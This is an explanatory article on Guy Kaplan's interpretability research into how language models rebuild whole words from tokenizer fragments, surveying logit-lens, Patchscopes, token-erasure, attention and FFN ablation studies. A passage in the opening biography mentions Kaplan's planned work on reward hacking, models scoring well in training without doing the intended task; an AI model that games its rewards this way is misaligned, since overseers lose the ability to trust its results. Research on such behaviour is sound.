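# Guy Kaplan on how language models assemble words from tokens

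## Who is Guy Kaplan, and what question does the inner-lexicon research ask?

Guy Kaplan is a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who studies how large language models represent words. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Before the model receives the text, a separate component called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, some of which are whole words and some only fragments. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) asked whether models put the fragments back together, and if so, where in the network and how. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

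According to a 2026 CV, Kaplan spent eight years as an officer in the Israeli Navy and later worked at Microsoft Israel, partly while studying for a master's degree under Roy Schwartz at the Hebrew University. Kaplan wrote the master's thesis on the inner lexicon and began a doctorate with Schwartz in August 2025. A month later Kaplan began a year's research visit to the University of Southern California to work on reward hacking (models scoring well in training without doing the intended task) and mechanistic interpretability (explaining a network's behavior from its internal parts). Kaplan's stated aims are to make language models more efficient and easier to interpret, starting with the tokenizer. Two 2026 papers are closely related to these aims. *Follow the Flow* examines how text-to-image models encode the words of a prompt, and *Vocab Diet*, led by Yuval Reif, examines how to build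 word forms from shared parts. In a third, less closely related paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts and found that new facts about places with plausible names damaged the recall of facts about real places, while even a million facts attached to random identifiers did almost no harm.

### Words in pieces

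Most current models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighboring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the list of units, called the vocabulary, reaches a set size. Frequent words end up whole and rare ones in pieces. The merges don't depend on meaning, so "unhappiness" may be split into "un", "h" and "appiness", even though "happiness" is a word. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that "Harvard" is a single token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one. A typo can also change a word's tokens entirely. Outside English the fragments tend to be smaller. Kaplan and colleagues cite token sequences up to 13 times as long as those for equivalent English text, and longer sequences make the model slower and more expensive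 to run.

Yet models usually recover the word. This is surprising, because a tokenizer normally cuts the same string the same way every time, so a model gets little training on the other possible cuts. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested how well models tolerate those other cuts. They took programming problems and changed only the token boundaries, so that "probable" might be split into "prob" and "able". Then they measured how far this moved the internal vector at the end of the prompt, using snapshots of the model OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training. The shift shrank during training in all the layers they examined except the last, where its average grew, and it never disappeared. Unusual cuts could hurt the model on easy problems, but they could also lead it to correct solutions that ordinary sampling missed.

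So the tolerance is real, partial and learned, but it doesn't show how a model handles a word split into several tokens. The model could leave the meaning of "unhappiness" spread over three token positions and draw on all three whenever the word matters. Or it could build one vector for the whole word early on and work from that. Both methods would produce sensible answers, so they are hard to tell apart from the model's output alone.

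Kaplan's team proposed that a model has an "inner lexicon", a set of words it can represent as single vectors, including words missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary. On their project page for *From Tokens to Words* (2025), they compare this lexicon to the mental lexicon, the store of known words that lets people recognize a misspelled word.

### What happens inside the model

To test the proposal one has to look at the network's internal vectors. Modern language models are transformers, and they process text in a fixed order of steps. An embedding table first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama2-7B, the Meta model for which Kaplan's team gives its main results. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network (FFN) transforms the vector at each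 position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention output + FFN output

The running sum at a position is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the hidden state. After the last layer, an unembedding table turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to predict the next token.

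In the models discussed here, attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the position of "un" receives nothing from "appiness". A word's last token is the first position where the whole word is available. If a model does assemble words, the result should appear there or later, so nearly all of Kaplan's experiments concern the last token.

### Two ways to read a hidden state

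A hidden state in a model of this size consists of thousands of numbers that people can't interpret directly. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, translates it into token predictions using the model's own final step. If *h* is the final hidden state and *U* the unembedding table, the model's prediction is softmax(*Uh*), where *Uh* holds the scores and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. The lens applies this formula to a hidden state from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers. This can work because all layers add to the same running sum, but it is not guaranteed to. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues found that the lens gave no plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT Neo. They also noted that a model may represent the same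 feature differently at different depths, which makes even sensible-looking results hard to interpret.

The only change Kaplan's team made to the lens was to compare hidden states with the input embeddings instead of the unembedding table. Input embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model, while the unembedding table is used to predict the next token, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The team wanted to identify the word the model was processing, not the one it was about to produce. Suppose they split "cats" by hand into "ca" and "ts". If the hidden state at "ts" matches the input embedding of "cats" better than that of any other token, the word counts as retrieved. The retrieval rate is the share of test words for which this happens.

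The model always receives a word like "unhappiness" in pieces, so the table has no entry for the whole word. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) had devised a method that gets around this, described in *Patchscopes*. The researcher runs the model on some text and copies one hidden state, then runs a second, unrelated prompt and replaces a placeholder's vector with the copied one. The model then continues as usual, and its output shows what it can extract from the vector. In one example, they took hidden states from successive layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great". The earliest states produced text about Great Britain, later ones produced text about the Great Depression, and Alexander appeared only after that.

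Kaplan and colleagues used the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the copied hidden state in place of X. The test succeeds if the model generates all the tokens of the original word.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information of their own. A correct repetition therefore shows that the model can get from the vector to the word, but not that the vector held the whole word. Few words end in a long fragment such as "appiness", so the model could infer the word from the fragment alone. It gets no further help from the original text, because the second prompt contains none of it.

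### From single neurons to stages of inference

The idea that early layers reassemble words is older than Kaplan's paper. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with a modified FFN whose individual units, called neurons, were easier to interpret. In the early layers they found neurons that respond to particular multi-token words, such as one that fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending", and they called this process de-tokenization. Near the output they found neurons that did the reverse, such as one that fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag" as part of spelling out "stragglers". These were selected examples, and the group called the overall picture very preliminary.

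Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same thing in Pythia, a family of open models. They trained simple classifiers, each restricted to a few neurons, to detect 21 compounds such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose two words mean something quite different separately. Many single neurons distinguished a compound from its component words almost perfectly, but in a much larger body of text they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Combinations of neurons were more selective. The summed activity of three neurons distinguished "social security" from nearly everything else in the data. Gurnee and colleagues inferred that early layers encode a very large "pseudo-vocabulary" of common phrases, spread across neurons that each respond to many of them. The inner lexicon is a closely related idea. However, the study tested only 21 compounds, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge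 that such classifiers offer limited insight into causes.

The broader frame came from Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024). In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, they deleted single layers from working models, or swapped two neighboring ones, and compared the output with that of the intact model. They did this on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and their wider analysis covered five model families from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the most likely next token. The middle layers were the most expendable, and swapping two of them did less harm than removing one. Removing the first layer was catastrophic in every model. The predictions spread over many tokens with no clear favorite, rather than collapsing onto one repeated token.

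From this uneven pattern, together with measurements of attention and of individual neurons, Lad and colleagues proposed that a model works in four stages.

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence from Lad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention in early layers concentrates on the closest preceding tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up meaning from context | A simple classifier best separates the "bank" of a river from the one that robbers visit in the middle layers, where the logit lens still shows no confident prediction |
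| Prediction ensembling | Turn meaning into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote specific tokens appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress specific tokens outnumber the promoting ones in the last few layers |

The borders between stages are approximate, since several stages may overlap within one layer and individual tokens may follow different paths. In the 2025 NeurIPS conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the team renamed the last stage "residual calibration". They presented the scheme as a hypothesis in the abstract, whereas they had called it a framework in the preprint.

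The deletions are the most striking part of the paper, but they are weak evidence about words. Lad and colleagues interpret the first layer as an extension of the embedding table that depends only on the current token. If that is right, removing it would ruin the output even if the model never joined fragments into words. They found better evidence by comparing attention in 16-token sequences that ended in a four-token word, such as "shenanigans" or "circumnavigate", with attention in sequences that did not. In one Pythia model, an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention, carried information to the last token of the word, most strongly from the first. The comparison sequences showed no such pattern. Information about the earlier fragments therefore seems to reach the end of the word, but the attention pattern doesn't show whether the vector there represents the whole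 word.

Kaplan and colleagues regarded the earlier observations as case studies and set out to test the detokenization stage systematically for words, using thousands of examples and four models of six to eight billion parameters: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B. Some test words were missing from the vocabulary, so the tokenizer had already split them into several tokens. Others were single-token words that the team split by hand or misspelled, so they could use the intact word's embedding as the known right answer.

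They call the lexicon "soft", meaning that a model may combine several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. Failing to find a list of words in the weights would therefore not easily refute their hypothesis. The hypothesis would still fail if researchers could not recover the whole word from the hidden state at the last token at any layer, or could do so for only a few words.

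## Do language models rebuild whole words from fragments?

Kaplan and colleagues first checked whether a model's hidden states differ between real words and gibberish, then looked for particular words inside the model. The numbers below are for Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed similar trends in these experiments, though some recovered more words.

### Words and gibberish

The team took 10,000 English words from a corpus of Project Gutenberg books, all of which Llama2's tokenizer splits into several tokens (53% into two, 37% into three, the rest into four). They made nonwords, such as "quadruropic" and "nonwith", by shuffling the tokens of these words while keeping each token near its usual position, so that "ing" still came at the end and "un" at the beginning. Both groups contain the same kinds of tokens in the same places, so no single token should be enough to distinguish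 a word from a nonword.

They then recorded the hidden state at the last token of each string and trained a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a new string as a word or a nonword based on the four labeled examples with the closest hidden states. The team used 80% of the strings as examples and tested on the rest, where guessing would be right half the time. In the first layers, the classifier did little better than guessing. Its accuracy rose between layers 2 and 6, reached 89% at layer 13 and declined after layer 20.

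As a control, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, such as "h" in "unhappiness". Accuracy was only 61%, which they describe on their project page as nearly chance level. They conclude that the distinction depends on the model having received the complete word.

The gap between 89% and 61% is consistent with the model rebuilding whole words, but the hidden state may only reflect how familiar a sequence of tokens is. After "un" and "h", the sequence could still continue in many ways, so there is little to distinguish a familiar sequence from an unfamiliar one. The model has the complete sequence only at the last token, so a familiarity signal would produce the same gap. Training a model to predict the next token would also be likely to produce such a signal, since shuffled tokens rarely follow one another in real text.

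The classifier's mistakes fit either explanation. It tended to mistake rare words such as "Unitarianism" for gibberish, and nonwords that resemble real words for real ones. The team also tested nonwords from a psycholinguistic database, designed to look plausible to people, and the classifier separated these from real words even more accurately. This eases concerns about the shuffling procedure, but invented strings are unfamiliar even when they look plausible. A better control would use token sequences that are common in training text but aren't words, such as stock fragments of code, and match them to real words by frequency.

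Some evidence also suggests that models of this kind are not very good at telling words from nonwords. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, gave small language models pairs such as "sending" and "monding" and checked which string each model assigned a higher probability after a single space. The best model with an ordinary tokenizer favored the real word in 87.8% of pairs made from frequent words. Models that read one character at a time did so in 97–99%. When the words appeared in suitable sentences, nearly all the models exceeded 90% on frequent words. This doesn't contradict the 89% result, because Bunzeck and Zarrieß measured the model's prediction before it read the word, not its hidden state afterwards. Still, their results suggest that at least small models depend heavily on context to recognize words.

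### Split words and typos

The next experiment tested whether the hidden state identifies the word, which would be much harder to explain by familiarity. Kaplan and colleagues took single-token words from a collection of Wikipedia articles and cut them at random into two to five tokens. They then applied their version of the logit lens to the last token to see whether it gave the original word, such as "cats" for "ca" and "ts".

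Retrieval began to climb after layer 4 and passed 80% near layer 15. For 93.2% of the words, the lens produced the right word in at least one layer. Counting a match in any layer allows many chances for a lucky hit, but such hits would be very rare because Llama2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens. A signal that "ca" and "ts" often occur together would not by itself point to the embedding of "cats". The choice of measure doesn't seem to matter much, since the team got nearly identical curves when they compared vectors by angle instead on a subset of words split before a suffix.

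They also misspelled single-token words by changing, deleting or inserting a letter. For example, "development" became "develpoment", which the tokenizer splits into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". At the best layer, again around layer 15, about 40% of the misspelled words matched the embedding of the correct spelling, and 66% matched it in at least one layer. This task is harder because the model has to correct the error as well as join the pieces, and only the original word counts as correct.

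Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found the same kind of recovery in newer models under a harsher split, with quiz questions broken into single characters. Like Kaplan's team, they compared the hidden states with the input embeddings, but they used a looser criterion, counting a token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any character position. At their best layers, the models recovered between 51% and 97% of the original tokens.

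However, the share of tokens a model recovered was a poor predictor of how much accuracy it lost on the questions. Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% and lost 4 to 8 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B recovered only a little over half and lost about as much accuracy as Gemma, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56–71% and lost more than 30 points. Yang and colleagues say that such differences between model families are hard to explain. But within each model, when they subtracted the part of the hidden states that pointed toward the recovered word, starting in early layers, the model answered fewer questions correctly. This suggests that the model uses the recovered word, whereas a successful reading with the lens shows only that researchers can find it.

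### Words outside the vocabulary

The split words all have their own entries in the vocabulary. To show that the lexicon extends beyond this vocabulary, Kaplan and colleagues needed the same result for words that the tokenizer always splits. They used Patchscopes for these words.

The team gives "unhappiness" as an example of a success. They run the word through the model without context, copy the hidden state at "appiness" from one layer and insert it as an input vector in the prompt that asks for a word twice. If the model then writes "un", "h" and "appiness", the team counts the word as retrieved from that layer and moves on to the next one.

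Of all the multi-token words tested, the model correctly repeated 64% from hidden states in layers 5 to 7 and 77.4% from at least one layer.

The results from the earliest layers make it unlikely that the model usually identifies the word from its last fragment alone. At the start of the network, the vector at the last position is just the embedding of "appiness", a kind of input the model processes all the time. If the fragment were enough, retrieval should be high from the beginning, but it rises steeply only around layers 3 and 4. The vector must therefore first gain information from the earlier tokens.

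However, the vector could hold a kind of list of the three fragments rather than a word, and the model could be reading that list back. Hidden states preserve much of the literal input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* by training separate models to reconstruct the input text from hidden states. On about half of their tasks, a model given only the reconstructed text answered as well as Patchscopes did with the hidden state itself. A natural control for Kaplan's experiment would be to run the repetition prompt on nonwords such as "quadruropic". If the model repeated those just as reliably, the test would be measuring memory for tokens rather than a lexicon.

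The failures are ambiguous too. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words that failed may be missing from the inner lexicon. That is plausible for some of them, since the classifier in the first experiment often misclassified rare words as gibberish. But the method puts a vector from the middle of the network where the model normally receives an input embedding. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this mismatch as inherent in Patchscopes-style methods. A model might have built a good vector for a word and still be unable to decode it when it is fed back through the first layers.

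Li and colleagues tested how much Patchscopes can miss by asking Llama-3.1-8B for simple facts, such as the currency of a country. The model answered 64% correctly on average when it received the questions as ordinary text, but only 38% with Patchscopes, even though they inserted the hidden state at every layer and accepted a correct answer from any of them. Patchscopes therefore missed information that the model had. These tasks differ from repeating a word, so one can't use the figures to correct the 22.6%, but they show why a failed decoding is weak evidence that the information is missing.

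A model may also understand a word without ever concentrating it in one vector. Asking the model to define the undecoded words in an ordinary prompt would at least separate those it doesn't know from those it knows but can't repeat from a single hidden state. Without such a test, 77.4% is the share of words that this prompt can extract, and the model's lexicon could be larger or smaller.

### Why retrieval falls in later layers

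Retrieval declines after the peak in all these experiments. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from representing the current word to predicting the next one. By the final layer, the hidden state at "ts" has to predict whatever follows "cats", and it no longer has to resemble the embedding of "cats".

Other measurements support this. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of 25 models. In English, their linear classifiers identified a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") with 80–100% accuracy in early layers and did worse in later ones. Accuracy for grammatical features such as tense and number stayed at around 90% or more throughout. The early-layer results for base forms call for some caution because the classifiers learned randomly assigned labels almost as well, which suggests they were largely memorizing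 word forms. Kaplan's team tested their word-or-gibberish classifier on words it hadn't been trained on, so it is less prone to this problem.

With Patchscopes, the mismatch at the input may contribute to the decline. Hidden states from deeper layers probably resemble the model's usual inputs less and less, which could also explain why retrieval peaks at layers 5 to 7 with this method but only around layer 15 with the logit lens. Not every model shows the decline. In the character experiments by Yang and colleagues, which used a looser criterion, recovery stayed high to the end in Gemma-2-9B and increased sharply in the middle and later layers of Llama-3.2-3B.

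### What happens to the fragments

If the hidden state at a word's last token were a list of fragments, a classifier should be able to recover them from it. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. For each layer, they trained linear classifiers to predict a token at or near a hidden state's position, from three tokens back to one token ahead, using only that hidden state. They trained the classifiers on 428,000 tokens of general text, then tested them on names in 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7B had completed correctly and on the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia.

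On their project page, Feucht and colleagues report that at the last token of a name or a multi-token word, both the earlier tokens and the current one became much harder to recover by around layer 10. Other tokens showed no such sharp drop. The result was the opposite of what the group expected, since they had thought that the state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" might store some trace of "Star". They call the effect token erasure and interpret it as a footprint of the process that forms words and names.

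They also ran the idea in reverse and used erasure to search for items in the model's vocabulary. Let *δ*(*t*, *i*) be the probability that a classifier gives to the correct token *i* places from position *t*, measured at layer 1, minus the same probability at layer 9. A large *δ* means that the model has "forgotten" that token. For a sequence of *n* tokens, the score is

erasure score = [*δ*(last token, 0) + Σ ± *δ*(*t*, *i*)] / (1 + 2*n*)

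where the sum covers every position *t* in the sequence and the two tokens before it (*i* = −1 and −2). The sign is plus if the forgotten token belongs to the sequence and minus if it lies outside. The score is therefore high when the model forgets the parts of a sequence but not its surroundings.

This method works poorly as a search tool. In 500 Wikipedia articles, Feucht and colleagues found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities. They recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or entities. Many of the others were longer phrases, which the group attributes to that model's vocabulary, which is four times as large. They call the evidence preliminary and note that nobody has a true list of a model's lexical items to compare the results with.

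The erasure is better supported than the search method and fits Kaplan's account well. Kaplan and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the retrieved word replaces the fragments in the hidden state instead of being added to them. The timing for artificially split words is consistent with this, since the logit lens detects "cats" most reliably around layer 15, well after the depth at which Feucht's group found fragments hard to read.

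The evidence is less clear for multi-token words. Patchscopes works best at layers 5 to 7, before much of the information about the fragments has been erased, and gets worse as erasure continues. One would expect this timing if the model were repeating a list of fragments, but also from the mismatch at the input, so it doesn't distinguish the two explanations. A linear classifier can also miss information that is still present in another form. The evidence that models rebuild words is therefore strongest for words that already have an entry in the vocabulary, while the claim about a larger lexicon depends more on Patchscopes.

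### The same question in text-to-image models

*Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem without asking a language model to repeat anything. Kaplan and Michael Toker contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing. In a text-to-image model, a text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and a diffusion model generates the image from those vectors.

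The team kept the vector of a single token, replaced all the others with vectors for padding, the filler that brings a prompt to a standard length, and had the model draw a picture from the result. If the token "lic" alone produces a pelican, its vector must carry the meaning of the whole word. To check whether each picture showed the item, the team used a second model that can answer questions about images. Its answers matched those of human judges in about 93% of the cases the judges checked. The items came from 1,053 prompts and included expressions such as "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge" as well as words.

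In 89% of cases, at least one token conveyed the item on its own, and usually only one or two did. In most of the remaining cases, the item was also missing from the picture for the full prompt, so the encoder may not have represented it properly.

The sufficient token was not always the last. The encoder receives "pelican" as "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced the bird. The main results come from T5, an encoder in which information also flows from later tokens to earlier ones, so any position can receive the complete word. The team also tested Gemma and CLIP, encoders that pass information only forward, and there the sufficient token was consistently the last. This supports Kaplan's earlier account, which focused on last tokens, because the word's position changes with the direction of information flow, as expected. CLIP is weaker evidence than Gemma because it concentrates most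 of the meaning in a special summary token and leaves little in the rest.

The other tokens were largely redundant. When Kaplan, Toker and colleagues masked them, the share of images that matched their prompts rose from 83.5% to 87.0%, about a fifth fewer failures. (The paper calls this match "alignment", in a sense unrelated to the goals of AI systems.) So the diffusion model can work from the concentrated representation alone. The test is weaker evidence about spelling or grammar, because a picture of a pelican shows only that the concept is present, and the vector may not specify the word "pelican".

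An item's representation can also depend on the other items in the prompt. Among 15,950 pairs of items from the same prompt, the team found that one item carried visual information about the other in 11% of pairs. Sometimes this changed the meaning. Given a prompt about a standing zebra next to a bus station, the model drew a zebra crossing. On 110 prompts with errors of this kind, the team replaced the misread item's vectors with vectors encoded from only the item and its modifiers, such as "standing zebra". With the FLUX-schnell model, this reduced the misreadings from 94% to 14%.

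Image models usually seem to need little more from the encoder than separate words. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) supports this with a text representation containing only the meanings of individual words and their order, without any context from the rest of the prompt. Images generated from it were as good, and as faithful to the prompt, as those from the full encoding. The image models commonly relied on the encoder only to join the tokens of a word and to keep track of word order.

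## How does a model assemble a word?

Kaplan and colleagues propose that a model assembles a word in two steps. First, attention brings information about the word's earlier tokens to its last token. Then FFNs at that position use this information to supply the word. The team supported the first step by measuring attention in ordinary text, and the second by reading and removing FFN outputs.

### Gathering the fragments

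Kaplan's team took 5,571 two-token words from 1,000 Wikipedia articles and ran them through Llama2-7B with their surrounding text. In each layer, they measured the attention weight from the second token to the first, which determines how much the second token draws on the first. For comparison, they measured the weight from single-token words to the token before them.

The team numbers layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second of the model's 32. In layers 1 and 2, two-token words had clearly higher weights than the single-token words. From layer 3 to layer 17, their weights were lower, having dropped by up to 90% from the peak. Words of three and four tokens showed a similar pattern. In the remaining layers the order switched back and forth, possibly because attention matters less there.

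This timing fits a model that gathers the fragments early and then works mostly at the last token. But attention weights show only where information can come from. To test whether the model needs that information, Yang and colleagues split words into single characters and blocked attention among the characters of each word. When they did this in the first five layers, they could recover fewer words from the hidden states in all three of their main models. Accuracy on quiz questions also fell sharply when they blocked this attention from an early layer onward, but much less when they blocked it only from later layers.

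That leaves the question of how attention finds the right fragments. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for the answer in the weights of the small version of GPT-2. An attention score depends on both the tokens and their positions, and in the first layer one can separate the two exactly. The part that depends on the tokens is

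token affinity = *e*ᵢ *W* *e*ⱼᵀ / (*σ*ᵢ *σ*ⱼ)

where *e*ᵢ and *e*ⱼ are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, *W* comes from the weights of one attention head, and the two *σ* are normalization factors. No text has to pass through the model to compute this. For the token "iens", one head gave the highest affinity to "sap" and the second highest to "Al", out of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. These complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". On average, this head's affinities distinguished the token pairs common in web text with an AUROC of 0.88, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

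The parts of the score that depend on position favored nearby tokens. GPT-2's first layer therefore tends to link tokens that are close together and often form a unit, including names such as "Peter Jackson". Kamoda and colleagues studied only one layer of a small model, and they can't yet explain what switches this linking off for tokens that are already whole words.

### Supplying the word

The second step builds on a 2021 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues, who described FFNs as key-value memories. In a simplified form,

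FFN(*x*) = Σ *g*(*k*ᵢ · *x*) *v*ᵢ

Each neuron *i* has a key *k*ᵢ, the pattern it responds to, and a value *v*ᵢ, the vector it adds to the output. The function *g* converts the match between the key and the incoming vector *x* into a strength. Kaplan's team hypothesized that the inner lexicon is stored this way. Under this hypothesis, once the last token's vector contains enough information about the fragments, it matches the keys for a word, and the values add the word to the residual stream.

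To test this, they repeated the experiment with misspelled words but applied the logit lens to the FFN outputs instead of the hidden states. The FFN outputs matched the intended word a few layers before the hidden states did, as one would expect if FFNs write the word into the residual stream. In any one layer, the FFN outputs matched fewer words than the hidden states did, but across all layers they matched 70% of the words at least once, compared with 66% for the hidden states.

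The paper's introduction states that an FFN output promoted the full word for 85% of the evaluated words, but its section on the experiment gives 70%. The 70% figure is better supported because Kaplan and colleagues also give it on their project page.

### Removing the word

If FFNs supply the word, removing the FFN outputs that match it should stop it from appearing. Kaplan's team took single-token words ending in "ing", "ion" or "est" and split off the suffix, so that "eating" became "eat" and "ing". For each word, they used the logit lens to find the layers where the FFN output at the suffix matched the whole word. These made up about 5% of layers, or one or two out of 32. The team set the matching outputs to zero and checked whether the hidden state still matched the word. As a control, they removed the same number of FFN outputs at random.

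They then did the same with the prompt "The capital of [country] is", using country names that are normally single tokens.

| Condition | Words retrieved | Correct capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Word left whole | not applicable | 95% |
| Word split in two | 85% | 88% |
| Split, random FFN outputs removed | almost unchanged | 74% |
| Split, FFN outputs matching the word removed | 18% | 41% |

The drop from 85% to 18% is partly circular, because the team used the lens both to choose the outputs and to score the result. The lens scores a word by multiplying its embedding by the hidden state. Since the hidden state is a sum, the score is essentially a sum too, with one term for each attention and FFN output. The team removed terms that favored the word, so the total had to fall unless other layers made up for it. The drop could still have been smaller if attention or the remaining FFNs had also supplied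 the word, but for most words they didn't.

The capitals test avoids half of this problem because the team scored the model's answer. Removing the selected outputs lowered the score by 33 percentage points more than removing random ones. But the lens still determined which outputs to remove, and random outputs aren't an ideal comparison. They can come from any layer, while the outputs that match a country's name may cluster in the layers where the model also retrieves facts about the country. A single FFN output may contain both the name and such facts, and setting it to zero removes both. A fairer control would remove outputs that don't match the name from the same range of layers. The test therefore shows that the model relies on these outputs to answer, but not that it relies on the name in them.

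When Yang and colleagues subtracted the recovered word from the hidden states, they used a narrower intervention, which left the FFNs alone:

*h* ← *h* − (*h* · *w*) *w*

where *w* is the word's vector in the unembedding table. They scored the result by accuracy on quiz questions, so the lens played no part in the scoring. In Llama-3.2-3B, they could recover only about a quarter of the tokens in the early layers, yet subtracting from there onward did great damage. Subtracting only in the last layers, where most tokens were recoverable, barely mattered. A comparison with an unrelated direction would make the result more convincing. Still, it is better evidence than the capitals test that models use the word itself.

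### Moving parts between words

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied the two steps with activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. To measure success without relying on the logit lens, they first ran each word through Llama2-7B twice, once as a single token and once split into two tokens, and compared the hidden states at the last token in layer 30, the second-to-last layer. A cosine similarity near 1 means the model ends up treating the split word like the whole one.

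This measure correlates with the model's behavior. Among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's most likely next token matched the one for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth. After "advance" and "d", for example, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as though "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter then paired splits that share a fragment but differ greatly in success. The model handles "po" and "or" well (similarity 0.91) but "err" and "or" badly (0.48). Both words end in the same token, so any difference at "or" must come from the first fragment, through attention. They copied the attention output at "or" in layer 1 from the run on "poor" into the run on "error" and let the model continue. Then they measured how far the result had moved toward the hidden state of the whole word "poor":

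gap closed = (similarity after patching − similarity before) / (similarity in the successful run − similarity before)

Over 6,409 such pairs, this single patch closed 53% of the gap. Patching layer 0 had no effect, and patching attention in later layers had little. After the patch, the model's most likely next token matched the one for the whole word in 28% of cases, up from 3.5%. For successful splits, the match rate was 60%.

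Attention also carries information between separate words, so the effect might have nothing to do with assembling words. To check, Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that works for both phrases and split words, the patch closed 6% of the gap for phrases and 51% for split words.

For the FFN, they used pairs with the same first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", which both start with "fo". The attention output at the last token is then nearly identical in the two runs, and copying it closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the FFN output in layer 1 closed 53%. Attention thus delivers information about the first fragment, and the FFN combines it with the second. These results confirm the two steps that Kaplan's team proposed, and the method avoids the circularity of their first ablation.

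### Why the lens finds the word later

The patches place much of the word assembly in layer 1, but the logit lens rarely finds a split word before layer 4 and works best around layer 15. The two methods can point to different layers because the lens detects a word only if its embedding is already the best match in the vocabulary, while patching detects information in any form, as long as it changes the outcome after the remaining layers have processed it.

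Busigin and Pinter found that the form is hard to read. Three attention heads carried most of the signal in layer 1, and their output vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 to the embedding of the whole word. The lens would probably miss such a weak signal, but later layers can use it.

The two teams also seem to disagree about later FFNs. Busigin and Pinter could remove the FFN output of any one layer after layer 3 with hardly any effect, whereas Kaplan's team did severe damage by removing one or two. The choice of layers may explain this. Kaplan's team reports that the layer in which an FFN output matches the word varies considerably, and they selected layers separately for each word. Removing the same layer for every word would affect the crucial output for only some words. A hidden state could also stay similar overall while losing the details the model needs to name a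 capital.

### Longer words and other models

Words split into more tokens take more layers to assemble, but only a few more. In Llama2-7B, the hidden state at the last token contained enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for three-token words and layer 6 for six-token words. The middle tokens relay information to the last one. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all the middle tokens with those from a failed run, similarity fell by up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words.

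They found both steps in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The depth varied with the models' positional encoding, the method by which a model represents the order of its tokens. For two-token words, the six models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, reached the 80% mark between layers 1 and 3. The five models that learn a separate vector for each position in the text reached it between layers 5 and 10. BLOOM, which uses a third scheme, fell in between.

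This division did not match differences in size, tokenizer or training data. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training corpus, but GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reached the mark at layer 1, while GPT-Neo reached it at layer 5. Busigin and Pinter suspect that rotary encoding lets attention select the preceding token in one step, while the other models first have to compute which position that is. They haven't tested this explanation, and doing so would require models that differ only in their positional encoding.

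GPT-2 learns a vector for each position. In the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the hidden state after layer 1 closed only about 2% of the gap, so the links that Kamoda and colleagues found in the first layer are probably just the start of a longer process.

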